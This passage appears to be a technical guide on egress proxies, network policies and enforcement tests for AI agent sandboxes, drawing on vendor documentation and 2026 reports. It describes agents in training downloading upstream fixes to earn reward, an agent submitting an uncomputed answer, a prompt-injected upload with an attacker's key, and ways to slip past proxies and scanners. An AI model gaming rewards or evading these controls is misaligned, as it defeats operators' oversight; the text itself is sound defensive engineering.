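6. If a rule allows it, the proxy opens its own TLS session with the real site, checks the site's certificate and sends the request on.
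7. The proxy decrypts the reply and returns it to the program through the first session.

The certificate check in step six is essential because the program never receives the site's own certificate and so can't check it. The proxy also has to apply its rules to the host named in the decrypted request and look up that host's address itself, so that a program can't use a false SNI or domain fronting to get around the rules.

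All of the agent's traffic must go through the proxy. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by an engineer who writes as simedw, describes how the AI company V7 ensures this. Each agent run gets its own virtual network, with a firewall that allows packets only to the proxy's address and port. The firewall drops all UDP traffic, including DNS, so the proxy looks up every domain name. The proxy refuses names that resolve to private addresses and connects only to the address it has checked, which prevents DNS rebinding.

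### Reading one repository and writing to none

Suppose the repair agent now delivers its fixes through an internal staging repository. It still has to download the company's code from code.example.com, but it no longer uploads anything there. The company wants a rule that lets the agent read the repository "company/shop" but not write to any repository on that host. An SNI rule can't express this, because all these requests go to the same host name.

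A decrypting proxy can apply such a rule because Git puts the repository and the operation in the request's path. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for the company's OpenShell sandbox, lists the paths. To copy a repository, Git first requests a list of its branches from a path that ends in "info/refs", then downloads the data from "git-upload-pack". To send changes, it uses "git-receive-pack". (The names describe the server's side of the exchange, so "upload" means that the server is sending.) The company's policy allows the two reading requests for company/shop and refuses everything else:

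| What the agent tries to do | Main request | SNI rule | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the branches of company/shop | GET /company/shop.git/info/refs | Allowed | Allowed |
| Download company/shop | POST /company/shop.git/git-upload-pack | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upload to company/shop | POST /company/shop.git/git-receive-pack | Allowed | Refused |
| Upload to a stranger's repository | POST /stranger/notes.git/git-receive-pack | Allowed | Refused |
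| Download a stranger's repository | POST /stranger/notes.git/git-upload-pack | Allowed | Refused |

The rule needs the path because the method alone doesn't reliably show whether a request downloads or submits data. Git downloads data with POST, which usually submits it. OpenShell's "read-only" preset permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, so it would stop the agent from copying the repository. A sample Cloudflare rule that refuses everything except GET would do the same. GET requests can also carry data out, so exact paths are safer, and OpenShell can limit the values after the question mark in an address.

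OpenShell's default policy was looser on downloads than the company's rule. According to a March 2026 preview of NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, Git could download from any repository on github.com but could not upload. Blocking uploads prevents the leak to a stranger's repository, but the agent could still fetch planted instructions from one.

A code host may also accept writes through its web API. In NVIDIA's tutorial, Claude Code tries to add a file through GitHub's API at api.github.com, and the proxy refuses because the policy allows only reading there. The log entry records the method, the path (which includes the repository's name), and the reason for the refusal. With the same details logged for allowed requests, an investigator could have told the two uploads apart.

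GitHub also accepts requests in GraphQL, a query language. Requests to read and to write data both go to the path "/graphql", and the request's body names the operation and the repository. The tutorial's finished policy allows any POST to that path, so its limit to one repository doesn't cover GraphQL. OpenShell can instead parse the body and allow only queries, which read data, and refuse mutations, which change it. To enforce the company's rule, the operator should use that mode or leave GraphQL out of the policy.

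### OpenShell's rules for each program

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that OpenShell's proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the calling program match the same policy entry. The operator can therefore let Git reach the code host but block a general download tool from connecting to it.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, the proxy identifies a program by getting its file path from the Linux kernel, not from the program itself. It also looks at the processes that started the program. The first time a program connects, the proxy computes a hash of the program's file, a short value that changes if the file does. If a later hash differs, the proxy refuses the connection.

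This is finer than a pod's address or a service account, but it doesn't separate the agent from its tools. An agent allowed to run Git can use Git's network access for any purpose, so the path rule still has to limit what Git may do. Permission for Python is even broader, since it covers any Python script the agent writes.

The first hash is also only as trustworthy as the file was at the time of hashing. Some entries in NVIDIA's sample policy use path patterns for programs in the agent's working directory, where the agent can create files, so a new program whose path fits the pattern would match the entry. The operator should keep permitted programs in directories that the agent can't change and list their exact paths in the policy.

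OpenShell inspects requests only if the policy entry specifies a protocol. Otherwise it checks only the host, port and program, and passes the traffic through without reading it. In the tutorial's finished policy, the entry for Python's package tools includes github.com and api.github.com without a protocol. Taken literally, this lets Python programs send anything to any repository their credentials permit, even though another entry limits Git to one repository. The operator should remove those hosts from the Python entry or add path rules to it, then test which entry applies when both match a request.

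Under the other default, the proxy logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA calls this "audit" mode and recommends starting with it, then switching to enforcement once the rules fit the agent's work. The schema reference has a sample entry for the npm package registry that specifies read-only access but no enforcement mode, so the proxy would log an attempt to publish a package and let it through.

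### Avalon-M1: a policy for the task

Agents in training have different reasons to reach forbidden sites, such as finding the answers to their tasks. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the company General Reasoning, describes training a language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In many of the training tasks, the model has to fix a bug in a public software project. The project's own fix is often already on GitHub, so a model with internet access can download it.

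In one audit, researchers had removed the repair from the history of each project in the sandbox. Agents still fetched the project or its repair from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions from a task collection called OpenSWE. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another collection, SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores. Nobody had planted instructions, and the agents were only pursuing their reward.

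Some of General Reasoning's sandboxes need network access, because preparing a task can involve copying repositories and installing packages. Its proxy gives each sandbox an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method, followed by presets for common package registries and then a default deny. The proxy checks each request inside the TLS tunnel. When it refuses one, it immediately returns an error with the reason, so the program doesn't hang as the blocked Git client did in the Cilium demonstration.

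A list of hosts wasn't enough to control access to package registries. Go programs get their packages through a public module proxy, which many tasks need. But the proxy also supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair, and forks (copies under other owners) carry the same version tags. The policy therefore denies every module path for the project and its forks, and puts those rules before the preset that allows Go packages. In the reverse order, the preset would match first and the agent could download the repaired code.

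Zarov and colleagues conclude that a policy "has to be written against the task, not just the host". This applies to companies as well as training. A repair agent and an agent that publishes finished packages may both need registry.npmjs.org, but only the second needs the paths for publishing.

Writing policies this way takes more work, and a deny rule blocks only the forks that somebody has found. If a task needs just a few packages, an allowlist of those packages is safer because it also blocks unknown forks.

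### When the policy changes during a task

General Reasoning's system replaces a sandbox's broader setup policy with the agent's policy before the agent runs its first command. Before it confirms the change, it closes every connection opened under the old policy, including tunnels still waiting for an outside server to reply. The agent therefore can't use a connection left open from setup to get the broader access, as it might with Cilium or AWS.

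On Cloudflare, by contrast, open connections switch to the new rules without closing, according to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*. A decrypting proxy can do this because it checks each request against the current rules, even on an old connection. However, a transfer already in progress might still finish, and the proxy can't check individual requests in a tunnel it doesn't decrypt. Closing old connections solves both problems but may interrupt legitimate downloads, so the operator should finish setup before changing the rules.

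### Beam: tunnels that carry the sandbox's identity

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, describes the network controls that the AI company Reflection used while training its Beam model. It gives two reasons for the controls. Agents with unrestricted access could harm outside systems, through their behaviour or the number of their requests, and they could find shortcuts to a reward, as Avalon-M1's agents did.

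The number of requests is a serious concern at this scale. Reflection's training produced more than 100 million task attempts in four weeks. If each attempt had downloaded one package from a public registry, that registry would have received about 41 extra requests per second.

Beam's design divides the work between two components. The first receives packets from a single sandbox, applies the network policy and "re-originates" permitted traffic by opening a new connection instead of forwarding the original packets. This component is separate from the software that isolates the sandbox. Reflection runs some sandboxes under gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between a program and the host, and others in small virtual machines, and the same network policy works for both.

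The second component is an egress service that all the sandboxes in a cluster share. Permitted traffic reaches it through HTTP CONNECT tunnels, and each tunnel carries the sandbox's identity and details of its policy, so the service can log every request under the right sandbox even though all the traffic leaves from one place. Source NAT removes the information about which sandbox sent a request, and Waldrep preserved it by running a separate proxy for each agent.

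The identity comes from a component outside the agent's control. V7's design also shares a proxy between agents, but each run identifies itself with a short-lived token that simedw says isn't hidden from the agent. If one agent passed its token to another, the proxy might apply the wrong rules. V7's proxy listens on a separate address for each sandbox's network, so it could refuse a token that arrives at the wrong address. In a design like Beam's, the egress service should accept tunnels only from the per-sandbox components, because anything else that could open a tunnel might claim any identity.

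A shared service can also cache files that many sandboxes request. Reflection's policy can send package requests to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot of a registry. A snapshot taken before a project was repaired would also keep the answer out of reach without a deny rule for every fork, though the Beam report doesn't describe using one this way.

### Keys that the agent never holds

A proxy that can read requests can also change them, so it can add the agent's credentials after a request has left the sandbox. Cloudflare compares this with two common alternatives. An ordinary access token in the sandbox is simple to set up, but hostile code can steal it. The sandbox can instead hold a token that only proves its identity and exchange it for short-lived access, but many services don't support the exchange.

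Cloudflare's alternative is an outbound Worker, a small program that runs outside the sandbox and handles its requests. If the repair agent requests a file from a private repository, the request leaves the sandbox without a key. The Worker adds the key from its own storage to the request's headers and forwards the request to the code host. The operator can replace the key in one place, and the next request from any sandbox will use the new one.

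Some client programs won't start without a key, so V7 gives them a placeholder, a meaningless value that the proxy replaces with the real key. OpenShell can also replace placeholders inside a request's body, for services that need the key there, but it holds at most 256 KiB of the body in memory to do so.

Injection prevents the agent from leaking the key, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the key. If the key allows writing to every repository the company owns, any program in the sandbox can write to them through the proxy. The company also needs the path rule from the earlier example, and a key with narrow permissions in case the rule contains a mistake. The proxy should add each key only to requests for one exact host. If a permitted host repeats a request's headers in its reply, the key comes back into the sandbox.

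Replacing a key can also stop a leak like the one in Cowork, where Claude used the attacker's key to upload the user's files. Cloudflare's sample code overwrites the header that carries the key, so an attacker's key there would be replaced and the upload would go to the company's own account. This fails if the service accepts another form of credential that the proxy doesn't remove. NVIDIA warns of the same danger with model providers, which an agent could reach with a stolen key if the operator adds their hosts to the ordinary policy. OpenShell instead gives the agent an internal name, inference.local, and adds the provider's key outside the sandbox.

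NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial lacks this protection because the user pastes a GitHub token into the conversation with Claude Code. The path rules still apply, but the agent could leak the token.

### Programs that reject the proxy's certificate

Interception fails if a program doesn't trust the operator's CA. Python, Node.js and other language tools may each keep their own list of trusted authorities, so adding the CA to the operating system's list isn't always enough. Reflection installed its CA in several trust stores and configured common package managers to use it. simedw sets five variables for the same purpose and warns that if one is missing, an agent may turn off certificate checks. The proxy would still control the traffic, but the agent might copy the disabled checks into code that later runs elsewhere.

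Cloudflare creates a new CA for each sandbox. For its Containers product, customers have to turn on HTTPS interception and add the CA to the trust store each time a container starts. Its Sandboxes product intercepts HTTPS by default and tries to install the CA automatically, according to an August 2026 preview of Cloudflare's documentation.

Other programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for a site. They reject the proxy's certificate whatever the trust store contains, and the Beam report calls strict pinning incompatible with interception. Interception also breaks connections to sites that require the client to present its own certificate, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key. OpenShell lets the operator exempt such destinations, but the proxy then can't read requests to them or add credentials. Each exemption should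 cover one exact host and one program. If the host serves many customers, replacing the program is safer than exempting the host.

Operators need to decide separately how to handle traffic outside ordinary web protocols. Cloudflare's Workers handle only ports 80 and 443, and the other ports stay open unless the operator turns off general internet access. As with AWS's firewall, the operator also has to block QUIC. The setup in Freestyle's *Inspect sandbox traffic with mitmproxy* does this by refusing UDP on port 443.

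### What the proxy holds and what it costs

Like AWS's firewall, a decrypting proxy handles the agent's traffic in plain text. If it also injects keys, a break-in could expose the credentials of every agent that uses it, which is worse than a breach of any one sandbox. Its logs can also end up storing the company's secrets, so they should record methods, paths and decisions but leave out credentials and message bodies.

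A separate CA for each sandbox limits part of this damage. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), each CA's private key stays in a process beside the sandbox, and no two sandboxes share one. A thief who stole one of these keys could impersonate websites only to that sandbox. With a company-wide CA, the thief could impersonate any site to every machine that trusts the CA. An agent proxy's CA should therefore not be on employees' own computers.

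Decryption takes processing time because the proxy performs two handshakes per connection and decrypts and re-encrypts all the data. Cloudflare, which runs its Workers on the same machine as the sandbox, calls the added delay "extremely minimal" but gives no figure. The descriptions of the Avalon-M1 and Beam proxies give no figures either. An operator should measure the delay with the agent's own traffic, particularly large downloads and streamed replies from models.

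Memory use can be more noticeable. A proxy that holds 256 KiB of each request needs about 250 MiB for 1,000 simultaneous requests. Caching can offset some of the proxy's overhead, because a proxy that decrypts a package download can keep the file and serve it to the next sandbox that requests it.

Operators also have to deal with new kinds of failure. When an outside server dropped a connection partway through a streamed model reply, V7's proxy closed its side, and the agent's software waited for text that would never arrive. V7 changed the proxy to send an error message before closing. Other connections failed without any signal, and V7 cut the time to detect them from the Linux default of about two hours to seconds.

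### What scanning request bodies can catch

A body scanner examines the data in a permitted request, which rules on paths and methods don't do, and can block or edit what it finds. According to NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware*, OpenShell can pass requests to a program that removes access tokens or rejects content a company prohibits. The scan happens after the policy has allowed the request and before OpenShell adds the real credentials. This means the scanner never has to handle the injected keys, and any working key it finds in a request must have come from somewhere else.

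Many scanners look for patterns. Traefik's *Content Guard* gives examples for a web gateway, including patterns for sixteen digits in groups of four, like a payment card number, and for the fixed opening letters of certain access keys. Such patterns are good at catching accidental leaks. If the repair agent accidentally includes a key when it copies a configuration file into a bug report, the scanner can stop the request.

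Patterns also produce false alarms. The card pattern matches any sixteen digits in a row, so it could block an order number. Card numbers include a check digit, and testing it would rule out about nine in ten random matches. No such test exists for most private data. A customer's complaint or a page of source code has no fixed form to match. OAG, a small open-source gateway, states that its pattern-based detection doesn't analyse meaning.

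Hostile code can evade a scanner's pattern matching by changing the data's form before sending it. If the code encrypts a file before putting it in a request, the proxy can remove the TLS encryption but has no key to decrypt the file itself. The code can also encode the data, which means rewriting it in a different set of characters. Reversing an encoding needs no key, but the scanner has to recognise it. Decoding the common formats before scanning helps, though a program can combine several or invent its own. Hostile code can also split data across several requests to evade a scanner that checks each request separately.

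Blocking everything that looks random would stop some encrypted files, but it would also stop images, compressed archives and ordinary Git uploads. Git compresses the files it sends, so a scanner that searches the raw request for a key's first letters would miss even a key that nobody had tried to hide. The scanner has to unpack an upload to check it properly, which is easier in the staging repository, where a program can read the changed files before they go to the public code host.

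Scanners work better when permitted requests follow a narrow format. If the ticket agent's help desk accepts only a ticket number and one of four status words, the proxy can refuse any request with additional fields or long text. Hostile code could then send little beyond its choice of valid ticket numbers and status words. The operator should also refuse request bodies that are too large to inspect fully, since the unchecked part could contain anything.

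Requests to a model API can't be restricted so narrowly, because the agent has to send free text, often including the private documents it is working on. Scanning can remove recognisable keys from that text but can't establish whether the rest should be sent. For these requests, the proxy protects the company more reliably by restricting which host the agent can reach, which operations it can use and which account receives the data.

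## Finding out whether a policy is in force

A policy protects nothing unless a running filter applies it to the agent's traffic. People notice when a filter blocks too much, because programs fail, but a filter that blocks nothing lets the agent work normally and gives nobody a reason to check. An operator therefore has to test from inside the sandbox whether the policy is being enforced.

### Six pods with the right label and no filter

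Amazon built Sandman to create sandboxes for training coding agents on a shared Kubernetes cluster. The service made 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks of October 2026. Some carry a label meant to show that the pod has no outbound access. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sandman* that all six pods they created with this label in a live check could reach the internet.

Unlike a pod's label in Cilium, Sandman's label did not select the policy that the network applied to the pod. A separate "outbound guard" blocked traffic, using packet rules that a setup container installs in the pod before the agent starts. Only one patched version of the provider, the part of Sandman that creates pods, installed the guard. The six pods got the label without the guard.

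All 2,540 pods already in the namespace with the same label had the guard. An operator who inspected a sample of them would have found nothing wrong, because the fault affected only pods created in another way. A test has to cover every way a pod can be created, including by scripts for checks and emergencies. The provider now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the rules, and the new version passed tests over TCP and DNS.

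Another live check found a gap in the controls on inbound traffic. Sandman's sandboxes accept commands over the network, and earlier versions didn't authenticate the caller, so an unrelated pod could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. Attribution would also be wrong if the ticket agent could run a command in the repair agent's pod, because the resulting connection would have the repair agent's address, label and certificate and would pass every check described so far.

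Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox, and an "inbound guard" admits only the training job's pods and the host machine. This protection was incomplete at first. In one experiment, only pods from a shared pool had tokens. When the pool reported an error, the training software created a pod directly, and 2,361 grading runs (4.3%) took place in pods without a token.

The guards slow down sandbox creation. In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median was 2.2 seconds without guards and 3.7 seconds with both. In a burst of 10,000 requests, half the sandboxes were ready after 154 seconds with both guards, compared with 100–104 seconds in three runs without them. An extra second and a half matters little for a task that lasts several minutes. It matters more for a sandbox that runs one short command, and its operator might be tempted to leave the guards out.

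A wrong label can also distort results. Yan and colleagues tested 500 known-correct repairs under different conditions, and 11 got a different verdict when the pod had no outbound access. If some pods are open and others closed under the same label, identical code can earn different rewards. Sandman therefore runs a probe inside each grading pod that compares its real settings, including outbound access, with the declared ones. The probe rejected all 240 pods with deliberately wrong declarations, though those errors concerned a time limit and a random-number setting, not the network.

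### When the sandbox cannot start

When a control fails, it either blocks traffic (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Sandman's outbound guard fails closed. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, which uses Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, fails open unless an administrator changes a setting.

GitLab's *security considerations* states that the platform's automated jobs, called flows, can by default reach only the GitLab instance, but this limit applies only if the sandbox starts. If it doesn't, the flow runs without it and the job log shows a warning, according to GitLab's sandbox documentation. The flow can then reach any destination that the machine running it can reach. An administrator's lists of allowed and blocked domains also have no effect, because the sandbox applies them.

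This can happen simply because a project uses its own container image without sandbox-runtime, or with it but without the three tools it depends on. It can also happen because the machine doesn't let the job create the namespaces that the sandbox needs. A warning in the log helps only if somebody reads it, and people rarely read the logs of jobs that succeeded.

People notice a sandbox that blocks too much far sooner than one that isn't running. When the WebSocket fault stopped flows from starting in June 2026, GitLab fixed it the same day. Nobody would have reported the same flows if they had run without a sandbox.

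GitLab now has a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job without the sandbox fails with an error, and a project can't turn the requirement off in its own configuration file. But GitLab only checks that the job has a command named "srt", the sandbox program's name. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation in that case. Sandman's probe, by contrast, tries to make a connection and observes the result.

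For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends a second network restriction on the host or cluster that runs them, such as a firewall or a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy. It stays in place whatever happens inside the job. Its allowlist can be broader than the sandbox's because it is meant to limit the damage when the sandbox is missing.

### Probes before every run

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect coding agents, so the researchers needed to know that the restrictions were on in every run. They work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They tested twelve models, each with a suitable agent program, on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Each agent tried each task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs.

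At the first level, the agents had administrator rights and an open network. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only, tightened the limits on privileges and sent all outbound traffic through a proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. Requests for unlisted domains returned an HTTP 403 error, and attempts to connect without the proxy were refused.

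Before each run, a series of probes tested the sandbox in three ways:

- Direct probes tried something forbidden and confirmed that it failed.
- Adversarial probes tried to get around a restriction, for example by connecting to a numeric address or another port, or from a child process.
- Enablement probes confirmed that permitted operations still worked.

If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started a new one, so a broken filter could not count as an agent's success or failure. The enablement probes, which check that permitted connections work, are easy to overlook, but they are needed because a sandbox with no working network would pass every test that only tries forbidden connections.

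The probes could show that the proxy enforced its allowlist, but not that the list was narrow. Davidovich and colleagues adapted the list from the default for Anthropic's Claude Code on the web, and it includes gist.github.com, *.googleapis.com and *.amazonaws.com. The benchmark's own solutions for 36 tasks need a total of 30 outside domains, only nine of which were on the list. Yet the allowlist alone made just one task impossible. For the rest, the researchers found the necessary files, or equivalent ones, through permitted domains. One task needed a model from Hugging Face, whose site was blocked, and they obtained an identical copy from Amazon storage. This was a legitimate solution to a test task, but it also shows that blocking a domain achieves little when a broad wildcard permits other sites that may hold the same files.

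### What the restrictions did to the agents' work

Seven tasks had no solution at the strictest level. Besides the one that needed a blocked download, six required the agent to write to a read-only part of the system. The outcomes on the other 82 tasks, averaged over all twelve agents, were as follows:

| Outcome (% of runs) | No restrictions | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
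| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Success fell by 7.4 points in total, 5.6 of them from removing administrator rights. The study introduced the allowlist at the same time as the file and privilege limits, so it can't isolate the allowlist's effect. Since all of these together lowered success by only another 1.8 points, a broad allowlist probably does little harm to the average task. A narrow allowlist for a particular job could reduce it by more or less, depending on whether the list includes everything the job needs.

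The averages hide large differences between agents. Over all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points under the full restrictions and Grok 4.5's by only 7.1. But Grok 4.5's cost per task rose by 167.3%, compared with 21.4% for Sonnet. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, and its cost rose by 16.0%. With only three attempts per task, these figures are better evidence that the agents differ widely than of how they rank.

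Most agents looked for another way when something was blocked, and many ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Even the restricted runs that succeeded used 26% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than successful unrestricted runs by the same agent on the same task. Davidovich and colleagues also ran Luna on each of two tasks 100 times with the restrictions and 100 times without. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks. Success stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code.

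An operator can predict much of this before running an agent. The researchers replayed the benchmark's own solution to each task under the full restrictions. For the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, agents' success rate fell slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the 32 tasks where it failed but another solution existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The company could similarly repeat the steps of a repair it has already finished under the new policy and see which ones fail.

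The study measured only the downsides of restrictions. The agents faced no attacker, so the results don't show whether the allowlist would have stopped a leak.

### Observing before enforcing

Many systems let an operator log forbidden connections without blocking them, as OpenShell's audit mode and AWS DNS Firewall's observation mode do. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, labels the logging stage Audit and the blocking stage Enforced. Auditing first helps the operator complete the allowlist, because the program keeps running and the log collects all the missing domains. Once the policy is enforced, a program often stops at the first refusal, so the operator discovers missing domains one at a time.

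During an audit, however, the agent can still reach the domains that the policy is meant to block. The operator should use test data and temporary credentials, and set a date for switching to enforcement. Somebody also has to review each domain before adding it to the allowlist. If an agent follows planted instructions during the audit, the attacker's host will appear in the log beside the package registries, and a script that turns the log into an allowlist would include it.

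An audit also can't show what agents do after a refusal. One of the benchmark's tasks needed a statistics package for the R programming language. In 31 of 36 restricted runs, the agent's request to the main R package site returned a 403, and agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. In an audit, the first request would have succeeded, so the mirrors would never have appeared in the log. The operator should therefore repeat the representative tasks under enforcement before relying on the list.

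### Monitoring refusals

After the switch, a record of refusals helps find missing entries and suspicious behaviour. Hubble, Cilium's monitoring component, can produce metrics labelled with the source pod and the refused domain. In the Agent Sandbox demonstration, the blocked clone only timed out, which has many possible causes. A metric showing a refused connection from team-b's pod to github.com would identify the policy as the cause.

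A count of zero refusals can mean that the agent requested nothing forbidden or that no filter was running. Sandman's six open pods would have produced no refusals. To distinguish the two cases, the operator can have every sandbox regularly request a test host that the policy forbids, and raise an alarm when no refusal appears. The company should own the test host, so that the host's log also shows whether a request arrived.

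Refusals in ordinary work are too common to treat each one as an attack. Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 of the runs under full restrictions, and 500 of these contained at least one refused outbound connection, so an alarm on the first refusal would have gone off in about one run in four. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, since the runs with a refusal had 10.5 on average and one had 171. Five of the 88 tasks with usable records produced more than half of the refusals of all kinds, and 14 produced none. An operator would do better to compare each agent's refusals with those in earlier runs of the same kind of job.

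### What a refusal shows about intent

A refusal record shows that a program in a certain pod tried to reach a certain destination and that the filter stopped it, but not why the program tried. The agent may have needed a file for its task, guessed a wrong address or followed planted instructions. A library may also have contacted its maker's server without the agent's involvement.

Repeated attempts are also weak evidence that an agent is determined to get through. In the study, about 62% of refused outbound connections were repeat attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already refused in the same run, with up to 86 such attempts at one destination. Package installers retry automatically, and the log doesn't show which attempts were automatic and which were an agent's decision to try again. The agents that worked through the R mirrors did choose to continue. They were looking for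 a package the task required, but in a firewall log they would resemble somebody testing the filter for gaps.

The absence of refused connections doesn't show that an agent had good intent. An agent that expects a block may never attempt the connection, and an upload to a stranger's account on an allowed domain isn't refused. Network logs also don't show what an agent did after a connection was blocked. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset that the policy made unreachable. In 13 restricted runs, the agent submitted the expected number anyway, possibly from memory, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. A network log would show the blocked download but not the more serious problem, which was that the agent had not computed its answer.

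An investigator has to read the refusal alongside the agent's own record to judge intent. A burst of refusals after a single install command suggests automatic retries. If the agent wrote a new program to reach the same host after reading the error, it at least knew it was working around a block. Even a single request deserves attention if it carried private data or came soon after the agent read a stranger's message. The operator can stop the sandbox before settling the question of intent, because containing a leak doesn't require knowing its cause.

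### A short test plan

The company can test its policy with six checks. Each should run in a pod that has the same image and isolation software as the real agents' pods and is created in the same way. The isolation software matters because, for example, gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman's outbound guard uses. The checks need a test host, here probe.example.org, that the company runs outside the cluster and that no rule allows. The company should repeat the checks after every change to the cluster, the sandbox image or the policy. The test with a stopped filter should run on a separate test cluster.

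| Check | What the operator does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed name | Fetches a file from code.example.com in the repair agent's pod | The download succeeds, and the log names the right pod and domain |
| A refused name | Requests probe.example.org from the same pod | The request fails, the log names the pod and the domain, and the test host receives no request (a filter that reads the SNI may let the TCP connection open first) |
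| A direct address | Connects to the test host's numeric address without giving a name | The connection fails, even though the program made no DNS lookup |
| Another pod's identity | Requests code.example.com from the ticket agent's pod, first normally and then with a test copy of any token or certificate that identifies the repair agent | Both requests fail; if a stolen certificate works from another pod, the operator knows that the design depends on keeping the key secret |
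| A failed filter | Stops the proxy or firewall, then requests both hosts and starts a new sandbox | Both requests fail, and the new sandbox either doesn't start or has no outbound access |
| A policy change during a session | Starts a long download from code.example.com, then removes that name from the allowlist | New requests fail once the change takes effect; the open download stops too, or the operator has a procedure for deleting the pod |
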